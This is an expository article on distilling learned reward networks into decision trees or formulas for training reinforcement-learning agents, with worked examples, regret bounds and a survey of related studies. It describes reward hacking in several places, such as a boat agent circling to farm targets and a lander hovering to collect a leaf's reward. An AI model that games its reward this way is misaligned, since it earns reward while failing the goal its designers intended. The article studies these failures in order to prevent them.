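# Training agents on a tree or formula distilled from a reward network

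## Reward networks, surrogates and the question of exploitation

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to earn reward, a number that some function assigns to each step of its behaviour. For many tasks nobody can write that function down well, so engineers train a neural network to predict which behaviour people prefer and use its predictions as the reward. Such a reward network can have many thousands of parameters, and nobody can tell from looking at them what the network rewards. One possible remedy is to fit a small decision tree, formula or program to the network's outputs, a step known as distillation, and to train a new agent on that surrogate alone. Most of the surrogate's appeal is that people can read it, but whether the new agent behaves better or worse depends largely on whether it can find behaviour that the surrogate rewards and nobody wanted.

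### A lander and its reward

In Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander*, a standard test environment, an agent has to set a small craft down on a pad. At every step the agent receives the state, which consists of eight numbers: the craft's horizontal and vertical position and velocity, its angle, its rate of turn, and whether each of its two legs touches the ground. It then chooses one of four actions: fire the main engine, fire the left or right side engine, or do nothing. The rule it uses to choose is called its policy.

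After each step the environment gives a reward, which is higher the closer the craft is to the landing pad and the slower and more upright it is. Each leg on the ground adds 10 points, and each frame of main-engine fire subtracts 0.3. A safe landing adds 100 points and a crash subtracts 100. The sum over an episode is the return, and an episode counts as solved if its return is at least 200. Many algorithms also discount later rewards, giving them less weight than early ones. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, and the agent gets no other information about what its designers want.

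Researchers who study learned rewards often hide a hand-written reward like this one during training and use it only to score the finished policy. They call a reward used this way the gold reward and treat it as the true objective.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set the pattern that most later work follows. A person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. The reward network assigns a reward to every step of both clips, and it is trained so that the clip the person picked tends to have the higher total. Meanwhile, the agent trains on the network's current predictions, and its new behaviour supplies new clips. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained on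 the true reward.

The Bradley-Terry model connects the totals to the choices. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, every item $i$ has a latent strength $p_i > 0$, and a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing $p_i = e^{r_i}$ allows the score $r_i$ to take any value, positive or negative. For two clips A and B with total predicted rewards $R(A)$ and $R(B)$, this gives

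$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{R(B)-R(A)}}.$$

Suppose the network gives clip A a total of 2.0 and clip B a total of 0.5. The predicted probability that the person prefers A is $1/(1+e^{-1.5})$, or about 0.82. The training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the person's actual choice, so it is 0.20 if they pick A and 1.70 if they pick B. If they pick B, the training update moves the two totals towards each other. Only the difference matters, so totals of 102.0 and 100.5 would yield the same prediction. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate the probability that one beats the other.

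The comparisons therefore do not determine the overall level of the reward, and they give no direct information about states that appear in no clip. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also notes that the reward is fitted to comparisons of behaviour but used to train an agent, and that this mismatch may lead to suboptimal policies. An agent looks for whatever earns the highest predicted reward, even if that takes it far from the behaviour that people judged.

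### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning high reward from the reward function used in training while doing badly on the gold reward. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) documents a case from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game whose score comes from hitting targets along the route, not from progress around the course. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

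That score was written by hand, but learned rewards have the same problem. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their comparisons at the beginning of training, the network captured only part of the true reward, and agents playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. This led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. Fresh comparisons during training would have exposed the flaw, but a frozen surrogate can't be corrected this way while an agent trains on it.

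Formal definitions of reward hacking differ in how broad they are. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions a hackable pair if they rank at least one pair of policies in opposite order. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines hacking relative to a base policy, some ordinary way of behaving. A proxy must correlate with the true reward on the states and actions that the base policy visits, and hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy yields less true reward than the base policy earned. In the paper's traffic simulation, average speed correlates with short commutes as long as cars drive roughly as people do, but the correlation breaks down once an agent optimizes average speed.

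The second definition is more useful for judging surrogates because it distinguishes hacking from poor learning. An agent trained on a crude tree may learn very little. If it also scores poorly on the tree, it has not hacked anything.

### What a tree or a formula looks like as a reward

A decision tree determines a reward through a series of yes-or-no tests. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) uses trees in which each test checks whether one number in the state or action reaches a threshold. The tests end at a leaf, a box-shaped region with one constant reward.

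Bewley and Lecue learned such trees for Lunar Lander from one person's comparisons. The first tree paid well for a vertical position near zero, whatever the vertical speed. The agent duly came down fast and crashed, while its return on the tree was high. For a second run they spread the same number of comparisons over more of the training. The new tree penalized descents faster than 0.55 in the environment's units, and the landings became soft. Cut down to three leaves, with the other numbers made up for illustration, a tree of this sort might read:

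```
if descending faster than 0.55:   reward = -1
else if height is below 0.1:      reward = +1
else:                             reward =  0
```

Anyone can check this tree in a few seconds, and a careful reader will notice a flaw. An episode ends when the craft comes to rest, so landing stops the agent from collecting more reward. A craft that settles after 20 steps in the +1 leaf collects 20 points. One that hovers just above the pad for 300 steps collects 300, although under the game's own reward it would lose points for burning fuel and never receive the 100 points for landing. This is a threshold exploit, in which the agent collects a leaf's full reward in a part of the leaf that does not deserve it.

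Trees in published experiments are somewhat larger. Those in *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) ended up with about 20 leaves on simulated aircraft-handling tasks. *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (Kalra and Brown, 2023) replaces the yes-or-no tests with probabilities of going left or right. Its trees can output either the average reward of all leaves, weighted by the probability of reaching each one (soft output), or the reward of the single most probable leaf (hard output). A reader can trace a reward back to a handful of decisions only with hard output.

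A formula computes the reward by arithmetic. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) prints a hand-written one that gets Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do backflips:

$$\text{reward} = \text{backroll} \times (1 + 0.3\,\text{height} + 0.1\,\text{vel\_act} + 0.05\,\text{backslide})$$

Here "vel_act" sums products of the robot's actions and velocities. The formula's output changes smoothly, unlike a tree's, which is constant between thresholds and jumps at them. The formula also has no upper limit. While the robot rolls backwards, each extra unit of height raises the reward, even at heights where nobody has checked whether it should. An extrapolation exploit occurs when an agent collects reward in states unlike any the surrogate was fitted on.

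A short formula can still be hard to understand. In *Learning Intrinsic Symbolic Rewards in Reinforcement Learning*, Sheikh, Khadka and colleagues (2020) used an evolutionary search to find a reward function for PixelCopter, a simple flying game. The function uses 22 operations, while the neural reward module they compared it with has 5,634 parameters. But one of the function's terms is the tangent of the cosine of the distance to the next obstacle, and Sheikh and colleagues do not claim that the function is interpretable.

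### Explaining a network, replacing it, or doing without it

A tree can be used only to explain a reward network, while the agent still trains on the network's own rewards. Kalra and Brown suggest distilling existing reward networks into trees for this purpose. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, instead show pairs of behaviours that start from the same state, with the average reward the network gives to each. They measure how well a stand-in for the human reader, trained on those pairs, predicts the network's rewards for new behaviour. A mistake in either kind of explanation may mislead a reader, but it does not change the rewards the agent trains on.

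When the surrogate replaces the reward network, by contrast, all of the agent's reward comes from the surrogate, and any mistake in it is a possible source of reward. This is the use that raises the question of exploitation, and very few experiments test it directly.

Bewley and Lecue, Bewley and colleagues, and Kalra and Brown all fit trees directly to preferences, with no reward network in between. Their results are good evidence of how agents behave under a reward that changes in steps. They are weaker evidence about distillation, because a distilled tree is fitted to the network's outputs, including its mistakes.

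### Four quantities to keep apart

A policy trained on a surrogate has a return under each of three reward functions. Fidelity, a fourth quantity, describes only the surrogate.

| Quantity | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Return on the surrogate | How well the agent learned to earn the reward it trained on |
| Return on the network | How the original reward network scores the same behaviour |
| Return on the gold reward | How good the behaviour really is |
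| Fidelity | How closely the surrogate's outputs match the network's on given data |

Comparing the policy's returns under the surrogate, the network and the gold reward helps to locate a fault. If the policy does well on the surrogate but badly on the other two, distillation probably introduced the error. If it does well on both the surrogate and the network but badly on the gold reward, the surrogate most likely inherited the error from the network. The returns are on different scales, so each needs a baseline, such as the return of a random policy or of one trained on the network. For the gold reward, the usual reference is the return of the best possible policy, and the shortfall from it is the regret.

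Fidelity is the easiest of the four to measure because it requires no training run, but relying on it alone is risky. The three-leaf tree above might match a reward network quite well on recorded landings simply because no recorded craft ever hovered.

Bewley and colleagues found a related gap. On two of their three aircraft tasks, trees predicted the direction of preferences more accurately than reward networks did, but agents trained on the trees did worse. Their measure of lost gold return is 0 for an agent that matches one trained on the gold reward itself and 1 for a random policy. The median losses were small, at 0.12 with trees and 0 with networks on the first task, and 0.05 with trees and 0.014 with networks on the second.

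### Two rival expectations

A simpler reward plausibly has fewer flaws for an agent to exploit. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes reward models that pick up features which merely accompany good behaviour, so that policies earn high learned reward but poor true reward. Removing those features from the input partly fixed the problem. A tree with a dozen tests has room for only a few features, and Bewley and colleagues give this as one reason for pruning theirs. People can also read a small tree and correct it before any agent trains on it. However, the features that survive pruning may not be the right ones. One of the pruned trees, with 17 leaves, used several that played no part in the gold reward.

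Skalse and colleagues give a reason to expect the opposite, that a cruder reward has more flaws. They imagine a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to its owner. A simplified reward that gives 1 for each room does no harm here, because it never ranks two sets of rooms in the wrong order. If the kitchen is worth 3, the simplified reward does harm, because it favours cleaning the attic and bedroom (2 against 1) while the owner would rather have the kitchen alone (3 against 2.5). A tree with hard output is a step function, and Skalse and colleagues also compare a smooth, bell-shaped true reward with a step function that looks like a harmless simplification of it. They find two policies that the two functions rank in opposite order.

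Their general theorem does not settle the matter, though, because it applies to the reward network as much as to the tree. If every randomized policy is allowed, two reward functions can avoid being a hackable pair only when one of them is constant. The theorem establishes that some changes of policy raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, but not how easily a training run finds them.

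The disagreement is therefore about which details of the network's reward are lost in the fit. A small tree is too coarse to copy most of the places where the network's reward is high by accident, which an agent might otherwise have exploited. It may also be too coarse to distinguish hovering over the pad from standing on it.

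## From reward network to surrogate to trained agent

Replacing a reward network with a small tree or formula takes seven steps. An engineer collects states, labels each one with the network's reward, fits the tree or formula to the labels, prunes it, rescales its output, freezes it, and trains a new policy on it from scratch. Because few experiments cover the whole sequence, the best evidence about individual steps comes from related work, in which researchers distil policies or parts of other networks, or retrain agents on frozen rewards.

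In a simple example, an agent starts at x = 0 on a one-dimensional track and can move left or right. The gold reward is 1 for each step spent between x = 8 and x = 10, and 0 everywhere else. Suppose a trained reward network matches the gold reward from x = 0 to x = 10, except for a narrow spike between 2.2 and 2.3, where it outputs 1.5.

### Collecting and labelling states

Suppose the engineer samples the track at every whole number from x = 0 to x = 10. The network labels the first eight positions 0 and the last three 1. No sample falls in the spike, so all the labels look correct. Eleven random positions would have had about a 10 percent chance of hitting it.

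With more than one coordinate, an even grid soon becomes too large, so the usual options are random inputs or recorded behaviour. *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (2026) uses random inputs to distil the policies of 243 simulated creatures. Each policy network labelled 1,024 inputs, half for fitting a symbolic policy and half for testing it. One of the resulting formulas disagreed with its network on only three of the 512 test inputs, but random inputs differ from the states an agent encounters. A random Lunar Lander state might have both legs on the ground and the craft high in the air, and a small tree that uses leaves to fit such states has fewer left for the states that do occur.

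States recorded from an agent's behaviour are all possible, but they tend to cluster. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied this with HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They varied how long the agent trained between collections of clips while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. The agent did better with 8 million total training steps than with 1 million, but new policies trained from scratch on its learned reward did worse. Nearly all the clips from the longer run showed good running. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the network overfitted to good behaviour and gave poor guidance to untrained policies. A surrogate fitted only to a skilled agent's states would also lack examples of the states a beginner visits, so it seems wise to mix in states from early and middle training.

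The network can label any number of states without further human input, which is the main argument for training a network first. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, found that a tree trained with the help of a neural network generalized better than one learned directly from the training data. Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, report a similar benefit for formulas. They trained networks on only ten data points from simple physical systems, with the governing equations built into the training loss, then used the networks to generate more data for the formula search.

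Those networks were reliable on the extra inputs, but a reward network may not be. Its output is close to a guess in states unlike any that people compared, and the fitting step weights that guess the same as any other label. Averaging several networks helps somewhat. McKinney and colleagues rescaled each network's output separately before averaging, and the average varied less outside the data than a single network's output did.

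### Fitting a regression tree

A regression tree chooses its tests by how much they reduce squared error. For a set $S$ of states with network labels $y_i$ and mean label $\bar y_S$, the residual sum of squares is

$$\text{RSS}(S) = \sum_{i \in S} (y_i - \bar y_S)^2.$$

A test on one feature with one threshold divides $S$ into $S_L$ and $S_R$. The algorithm tries every feature and every candidate threshold and keeps the test with the largest value of

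$$\text{RSS}(S) - \text{RSS}(S_L) - \text{RSS}(S_R).$$

It then repeats the search inside each part, up to a size limit. Each leaf's reward is the mean label of its states. CART, the standard algorithm for classification and regression trees, uses this rule. Bewley and Lecue use it too, but with estimates derived from preferences instead of network labels.

On the track, the eleven labels have a mean of 3/11, or 0.273, and an RSS of 2.18. A split at 6.5 leaves an error of 0.75, because the state at 7 lands among the rewarded ones. A split at 8.5 leaves 0.89. A split at 7.5 separates the zeros from the ones and leaves no error, so the two-leaf tree is:

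```
if x >= 7.5:   reward = 1
else:          reward = 0
```

The tree matches the network on every sampled state, but between 7.5 and 8 it gives 1 where the network gives 0. Its upper leaf has no maximum x, so it also gives 1 at x = 12. Any threshold above 7 and up to 8 would have fitted the samples equally well. The value 7.5 comes from placing thresholds halfway between neighbouring data values, a convention that Bewley and colleagues mention as one option. Bewley and Lecue use the data values themselves as thresholds. That would have given the correct threshold, "x >= 8", but only because one sample happened to lie on the boundary.

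CART is greedy, choosing the best next test without looking further ahead. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, notes that this often leads to a worse tree overall. Finding the best whole tree is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives an algorithm that distills a network into a tree in polynomial time by using the network's internal representation as well as its outputs, provided that this representation encodes the tree's intermediate steps in a simple linear way. Whether reward networks meet that condition is an open question.

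Greedy splitting can miss the spike. Suppose the engineer samples 1,000 evenly spaced positions, ten of which fall in the spike. The first split is now at 8 and removes 87 percent of the error. Isolating the spike takes two more splits, at 2.3 and then at 2.2, and the first of these removes only 3 percent of the remaining error. An algorithm that stops when a split gains less than 5 percent never reaches the second, which would have removed the rest. The resulting two-leaf tree averages the spike into a reward of 0.019 for the whole stretch below 8, while a tree with four leaves copies the spike exactly.

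### Soft trees

A tree of yes-or-no tests can't be trained by gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, because a tiny shift in a threshold usually changes no output at all. Kalra and Brown avoid the problem with a soft tree, building on the design of Frosst and Hinton. Each internal node $i$ sends an input $\mathbf{x}$ to the left with probability

$$p_i(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{w}_i + b_i)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

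and to the right otherwise. Training adjusts the weights $\mathbf{w}_i$ and the offset $b_i$, and $\beta$ controls how sharp the decision is. Since the node tests a weighted sum of all the features, its boundary can run at a slant, which makes it more flexible than a CART test and harder to put into words. A tree of depth $d$ has $2^d - 1$ of these nodes and $2^d$ leaves. The probability $P^\ell(\mathbf{x})$ of reaching leaf $\ell$ is the product of the probabilities along its path.

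A leaf holds a probability distribution $\mathbf{Q}^\ell$ over a list $\mathbf{R}$ of reward values that the engineer fixes in advance. The list can contain every reward the tree may give, such as 0, 1, 2 and 3, or only a minimum and a maximum between which each leaf interpolates. The soft output averages over all leaves:

$$r(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_\ell P^\ell(\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{Q}^\ell \cdot \mathbf{R}).$$

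The hard output uses only the leaf with the largest $P^\ell(\mathbf{x})$. An interpolating leaf outputs its weighted mean, and a leaf with a full list outputs its most probable value.

On the track, one node with weight 1, offset −7.5 and $\beta = 2$ is enough, with a left leaf worth 1 and a right leaf worth 0. Between x = 7 and x = 8, the soft output rises from 0.27 to 0.73, while the hard output goes from 0 to 1. The soft reward therefore rises gradually towards the goal, although the network's reward jumps there. With $\beta = 20$, this gradual rise almost disappears, and the soft output at x = 7 drops to 0.00005.

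Kalra and Brown ran into two faults while fitting. In a gridworld whose true rewards were 0, 1, 2 and 3, leaves with a full list only ever had 0 or 3 as their most probable value, so two of the four rewards never appeared in the hard output. Interpolating leaves did not have this problem. And in trees for the Atari game Breakout, no input ever reached some of the leaves. Kalra and Brown then added a penalty for each node,

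$$-\lambda\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\log \alpha_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-\alpha_i)\right],$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the average share of inputs that the node sends left and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. It is smallest when a node sends half its inputs each way. That brings unused leaves into play, but it also works against any node whose job is to pick out something rare. On the track, only 3 of the 11 sampled states belong in the rewarded leaf.

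An engineer could distil a reward network into the same kind of tree by keeping this architecture and replacing the preference loss with the squared difference between the tree's soft output and the network's reward.

### Fitting a formula

Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits the data. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) describes PySR, a widely used program for this, in detail. PySR keeps several populations of candidate formulas. It repeatedly draws a few formulas at random from a population, usually picks the one that fits best, and makes a changed copy, for instance by swapping an operator or exchanging parts with another formula. The copy replaces the oldest member of the population. From time to time, PySR also simplifies the algebra and tunes the constants numerically. It returns the most accurate formula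 it has found at each length.

Length here means the number of nodes when the formula is drawn as a tree, so $2x + 3$ has five: two operators, two constants and a variable. The traditional way to trade error against length is to minimize

$$\ell(E) = \ell_{\text{pred}}(E) + \lambda\, C(E),$$

where $\ell_{\text{pred}}$ is the prediction error of formula $E$, $C(E)$ its length and $\lambda$ a fixed price per node. PySR instead penalizes whichever lengths have recently become common in the population, so that the search keeps exploring short and long formulas alike.

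For the track, the least-squares line is easy to compute. The mean position is 5 and the mean label 0.273. The squared distances of the positions from 5 add up to 110, and the products of those distances with the labels add up to 3 + 4 + 5 = 12. The slope is therefore 12/110 = 0.109 and the intercept 0.273 − 5 × 0.109 = −0.273, which gives the formula 0.109x − 0.273. Some other short formulas, each with its best constants, compare with it as follows:

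| Formula | Nodes | Mean squared error on the 11 states |
|---|---|---|
| 0.273 | 1 | 0.198 |
| 0.070x | 3 | 0.101 |
| 0.109x − 0.273 | 5 | 0.079 |
| 0.0097 · x · x | 5 | 0.057 |

With a penalty of 0.01 per node, the search selects the last formula, and with 0.03 it selects the shorter 0.070x. A search that may multiply x by itself would therefore not select the straight line, but the line is easier to reason about and already differs from the tree in the important ways. It gives −0.27 at the start, 0.60 at x = 8 and 0.82 at x = 10, and keeps rising after that. Like the tree, it omits the spike entirely.

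Two studies reached opposite conclusions about which formula to take from such a list. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) replaced a learned model of a moving system with formulas. The formula with the smallest pointwise error had a complexity of 30, but one with a complexity of 23 did better over whole simulated trajectories. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) replaced a learned training algorithm with formulas, and there the formula with the smallest error consistently gave better results than the one PySR chose as a compromise between error and length. Neither study distilled a reward, but in both, pointwise error alone didn't show which formula would work best, and the researchers had to run the formulas to find out.

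Unlike a tree, a formula can also divide by something close to zero, which can send its output towards infinity. In *Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Emulation of Proton Collective Flow* (2026), a nuclear physics paper, one criterion for choosing a formula was that it have no such singularity within the range of the data. That is reasonable for interpolating measurements, but an agent can leave that range, so a reward formula needs the same check over every state the agent could reach.

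### Pruning

A tree usually grows larger than it should be, and pruning then merges pairs of leaves, starting with those whose separation matters least by a measure the engineer chooses. The simplest measure is squared error on the labelled states plus a penalty for each leaf. It counts all states equally, so it gives little weight to a feature that appears in few of them. In Lunar Lander, for example, the legs touch the ground mostly in the last moments of an episode, so a tree pruned by average error could easily lose its splits on leg contact.

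A distilled policy is better judged by its score in the task than by how closely it imitates the original network. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) distils policy networks into trees of up to 1,024 leaves, then prunes them step by step and records the task score at each size. Even before pruning, a tree's score could differ widely from that of the network it imitated. A tree copied from one Lunar Lander network averaged 233 points against the network's 149, while on HalfCheetah the tree scored 5,023 against 8,898. The equivalent test for a reward tree is to train an agent on the tree at every size under consideration, which takes far more compute than running a finished policy.

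### Rescaling, freezing and training

Preference comparisons leave the overall level of a network's reward undetermined, so the level that a surrogate inherits is largely arbitrary. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number does not change which policies are better, though it can disrupt a learning algorithm tuned for rewards of a certain size. Adding a constant to every reward shifts all returns equally if episodes have the same length, but it can change which policies are better if their lengths differ. Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it finds an exit. Leaving after 10 steps gives a return of −10, and wandering for 100 steps gives −100. Adding 2 to every reward changes these returns to 10 and 100, so wandering becomes the better policy.

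Bewley and colleagues shift their estimated returns so that either the lowest or the highest is zero, which gives them all the same sign, and scale their spread to the average episode length. They find that this helps both training and interpretability. When the agent can end an episode, the choice of sign helps define the task, because positive rewards favour long episodes and negative rewards favour short ones.

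Some simplifications don't change the task. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) convert a learned reward into a simpler but equivalent one before showing it to people. Their method can simplify the reward only as far as equivalence permits. An engineer can make a surrogate as small as they like, but it is a different reward from the original.

Once the scale is set, the engineer freezes the surrogate and trains a policy that starts from random weights. The old policy already behaves well and may never enter the states where the surrogate is wrong, although continuing with it would be quicker. Errors are also harder to correct here than in other uses of distillation. When Tan and colleagues swap a formula into a network, they can keep training the remaining layers to compensate for the formula's errors. After a reward network has been swapped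 out, only the agent is left to train, and it gains reward wherever the surrogate scores its behaviour too highly.

A fresh policy can fail even when it trains on the reward network itself rather than a surrogate. McKinney and colleagues also tested a small two-room world in which the agent should stay in the inner room. With a single learned reward network, some new policies did much better than the agent that had trained alongside the network, but almost as many did much worse, earning close to nothing. With the average of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original agent. A surrogate should therefore be compared with a group of fresh policies trained on the network, not with the agent that trained alongside it.

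The length of training also affects the results. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports training new policies on rewards that its method had corrected with human feedback. In a simulated pandemic, longer training improved the policies further, but in a blood-glucose task, performance deteriorated when policy training ran for many more steps than reward learning had. The paper recommends using the same number of steps in both phases. That is sound advice for getting a usable policy, but a surrogate that works only when training stops early is still flawed, so a test for exploits should run longer.

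### Fitting a tree to preferences without a network

Bewley and colleagues learn their trees directly, using a different four-stage procedure. It starts with whole trajectories (recorded episodes) and a person's choices between pairs of them.

First, the method estimates a return $g_i$ for each trajectory $i$, choosing the values that make the person's choices most probable under the Bradley-Terry model. Second, it spreads each return evenly over the trajectory's $T_i$ steps. A leaf's reward is the average of these per-step shares over the steps in the leaf. Suppose two 10-step trajectories have returns of 10 and 0. A leaf that contains six steps of the first and two of the second gets a reward of (6 × 1 + 2 × 0)/8 = 0.75.

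Third, Bewley and colleagues grow the tree. Bewley and Lecue had used the CART rule to choose splits. Bewley and colleagues also tried choosing the split that most reduces the number of human choices the tree predicts wrongly, which did better on most of their measures. Fourth, they prune the tree by merging leaves one pair at a time and keeping the version with the lowest sum of wrong predictions and a penalty on the number of leaves. They regrow the tree from scratch as new comparisons arrive, because trees that kept growing from their previous state got stuck with poor early splits.

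The second stage is the weak point because it gives every step of a good episode the same credit, so a leaf can receive a high reward just because good episodes tend to pass through it. A reward network labels each state separately, so distillation can skip the first two stages. Distillation can also use as many states as the engineer chooses to label, while the direct method has only the recorded trajectories. But a directly learned tree cannot inherit errors from a network. On the track, it could not have learned the spike unless the people comparing trajectories had preferred those that stayed near 2.25.

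Formulas can also be found without the reward network, but the example in the literature needs the gold reward. Sheikh and colleagues rank candidate formulas by the task score of a policy trained on each one, which requires already having a way to measure the desired outcome.

### Labelling the states that the new policy visits

All the steps so far use states chosen before the new policy exists, and that policy may visit entirely different ones. Policy distillation has long had the same problem. When a student copying an expert's actions makes a mistake, it can land in a state the expert never showed it and make more mistakes there. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that a student that errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the expert's states can make up to $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps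 when it acts for itself. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, that is up to 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if the errors were independent.

Their remedy is called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The student acts, the expert labels each state the student visited with the action the expert would have taken, and the student trains again on all the data collected so far. After enough rounds, the upper bound on the number of mistakes grows roughly in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) adapted DAgger to trees in a method named VIPER. In each round, the student is a CART tree trained on a resampled dataset, in which a state appears more often the more reward a wrong action there could lose. Cross-validation picks the best tree from all rounds. The resulting trees were about a tenth the size of those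 from plain DAgger and still played a simplified version of Pong perfectly.

Applied to rewards, the loop works like this:

1. Fit a surrogate to an initial set of states labelled by the reward network.
2. Train a policy on the surrogate.
3. Run the policy and record the states it visits.
4. Label those states with the network and add them to the data.
5. Refit the surrogate and return to step 2.

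In DAgger the student acts, but here it is a reward function whose errors show up only in the behaviour of a policy trained on it, so each round requires a full training run. The new states are unusually informative because training steers the policy towards states where the surrogate's reward is high, including those where it is too high, whereas a DAgger student reaches unfamiliar states by accident. DAgger's guarantee does not carry over, because it concerns copied actions rather than rewards and assumes a learner with properties that tree-fitting lacks, as Bastani and colleagues acknowledge for VIPER.

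On the track, a single extra label shrinks the stretch of unearned reward from 0.5 to 0.2 if the loop adds x = 7.6 with the network's label of 0. This moves the midpoint between the last unrewarded state and the first rewarded one from 7.5 to 7.8.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, object that this kind of data collection adds some states the teacher would never have met, which then affect the structure of the tree. The objection is stronger for rewards, because a reward network is least reliable in states far from the comparisons that trained it, and the loop uses its labels there as corrections. Suppose a later round adds x = 2.25, where the network mistakenly gives a reward of 1.5. A two-leaf tree still splits at 7.8, but now gives 0.15 everywhere below that point. A four-leaf tree gives the new state its own leaf,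 with a reward of 1.5 from 2.125 to 2.625. This leaf reproduces the network's mistake over a range five times as wide as the original.

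## How a small error in the surrogate becomes a large loss of performance

How much an error in the surrogate harms the trained agent depends partly on the error's size, but mostly on how much time the agent spends where the error is. Slight errors everywhere reduce the agent's gold return only a little, but a large error in a single state can eliminate nearly all of it. That large error may barely change the average error over recorded data.

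### When the error is small everywhere

Let $J_{\text{gold}}(\pi)$ be the return that a policy $\pi$ earns on the gold reward and $J_{\text{sur}}(\pi)$ the return it earns on the surrogate. Both are discounted, so a reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as an immediate one. The difference between them is the policy's overpayment:

$$O(\pi) = J_{\text{sur}}(\pi) - J_{\text{gold}}(\pi).$$

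If the two rewards never differ by more than $e$ in any state, the overpayment has a limit:

$$|O(\pi)| \le e + \gamma e + \gamma^2 e + \dots = \frac{e}{1-\gamma}.$$

Now let $\pi^*$ be the best policy for the gold reward and $\hat\pi$ the best policy for the surrogate. The regret of $\hat\pi$ is $J_{\text{gold}}(\pi^*) - J_{\text{gold}}(\hat\pi)$. Writing each gold return as a surrogate return minus an overpayment gives

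$$\text{regret} = \big[J_{\text{sur}}(\pi^*) - J_{\text{sur}}(\hat\pi)\big] + O(\hat\pi) - O(\pi^*) \le O(\hat\pi) - O(\pi^*) \le \frac{2e}{1-\gamma}.$$

The term in square brackets is never positive, because no policy earns more on the surrogate than $\hat\pi$. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) proves the same bound for an agent that reuses a policy from one task in another.

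If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the greatest possible return is 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. With $e = 0.01$, the regret is at most 0.02/0.01 = 2, which is 2 percent of the greatest possible return. The regret can be that large when, for example, an agent chooses once between two rooms and stays there for good. Room A gives a reward of 0.52 per step and room B gives 0.50, but the surrogate gives 0.51 for both. The agent may therefore choose room B and lose 0.02 per step, or 2 in total after discounting.

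Training rarely finds the best policy for the surrogate, but the argument barely changes. The limit on how much the surrogate can overestimate a policy's return holds for any policy, as *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2019) also shows. If the trained policy falls short of the best surrogate return by some amount, the bound on regret grows by the same amount.

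A tree needs enough leaves to meet the condition. If the gold reward varies continuously from 0 to 1, a leaf that predicts a constant reward can stay within $e$ of it only over a range of $2e$, so keeping the error to 0.01 takes at least 50 leaves. A tree with 20 leaves, about the size that Bewley and colleagues ended up with, can't get the error below 0.025 even with perfect thresholds. An error of 0.025 still limits the regret to 5.

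Jumps in the reward are a bigger problem. On the one-dimensional track, the gold reward jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 8, while the two-leaf tree jumps at 7.5. Between those points the error is 1, so the bound is 200, which guarantees nothing because it is twice the greatest possible return. If a formula keeps rising outside the data, its error may have no upper limit. Laidlaw and colleagues reject definitions of a good proxy that rely on a uniform error limit, because in many realistic cases of reward hacking the proxy is wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in some states.

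### When the error is small only on average

Engineers can't check a surrogate against the gold reward in every state, but they can measure its average error $\bar e$ over a dataset. Suppose 10,000 states appear equally often in the data, and the surrogate is exactly right in all but one, which it overvalues by 1. The average error is then 0.0001. If $\bar e$ could replace $e$ in the bound, the regret would be at most 0.02.

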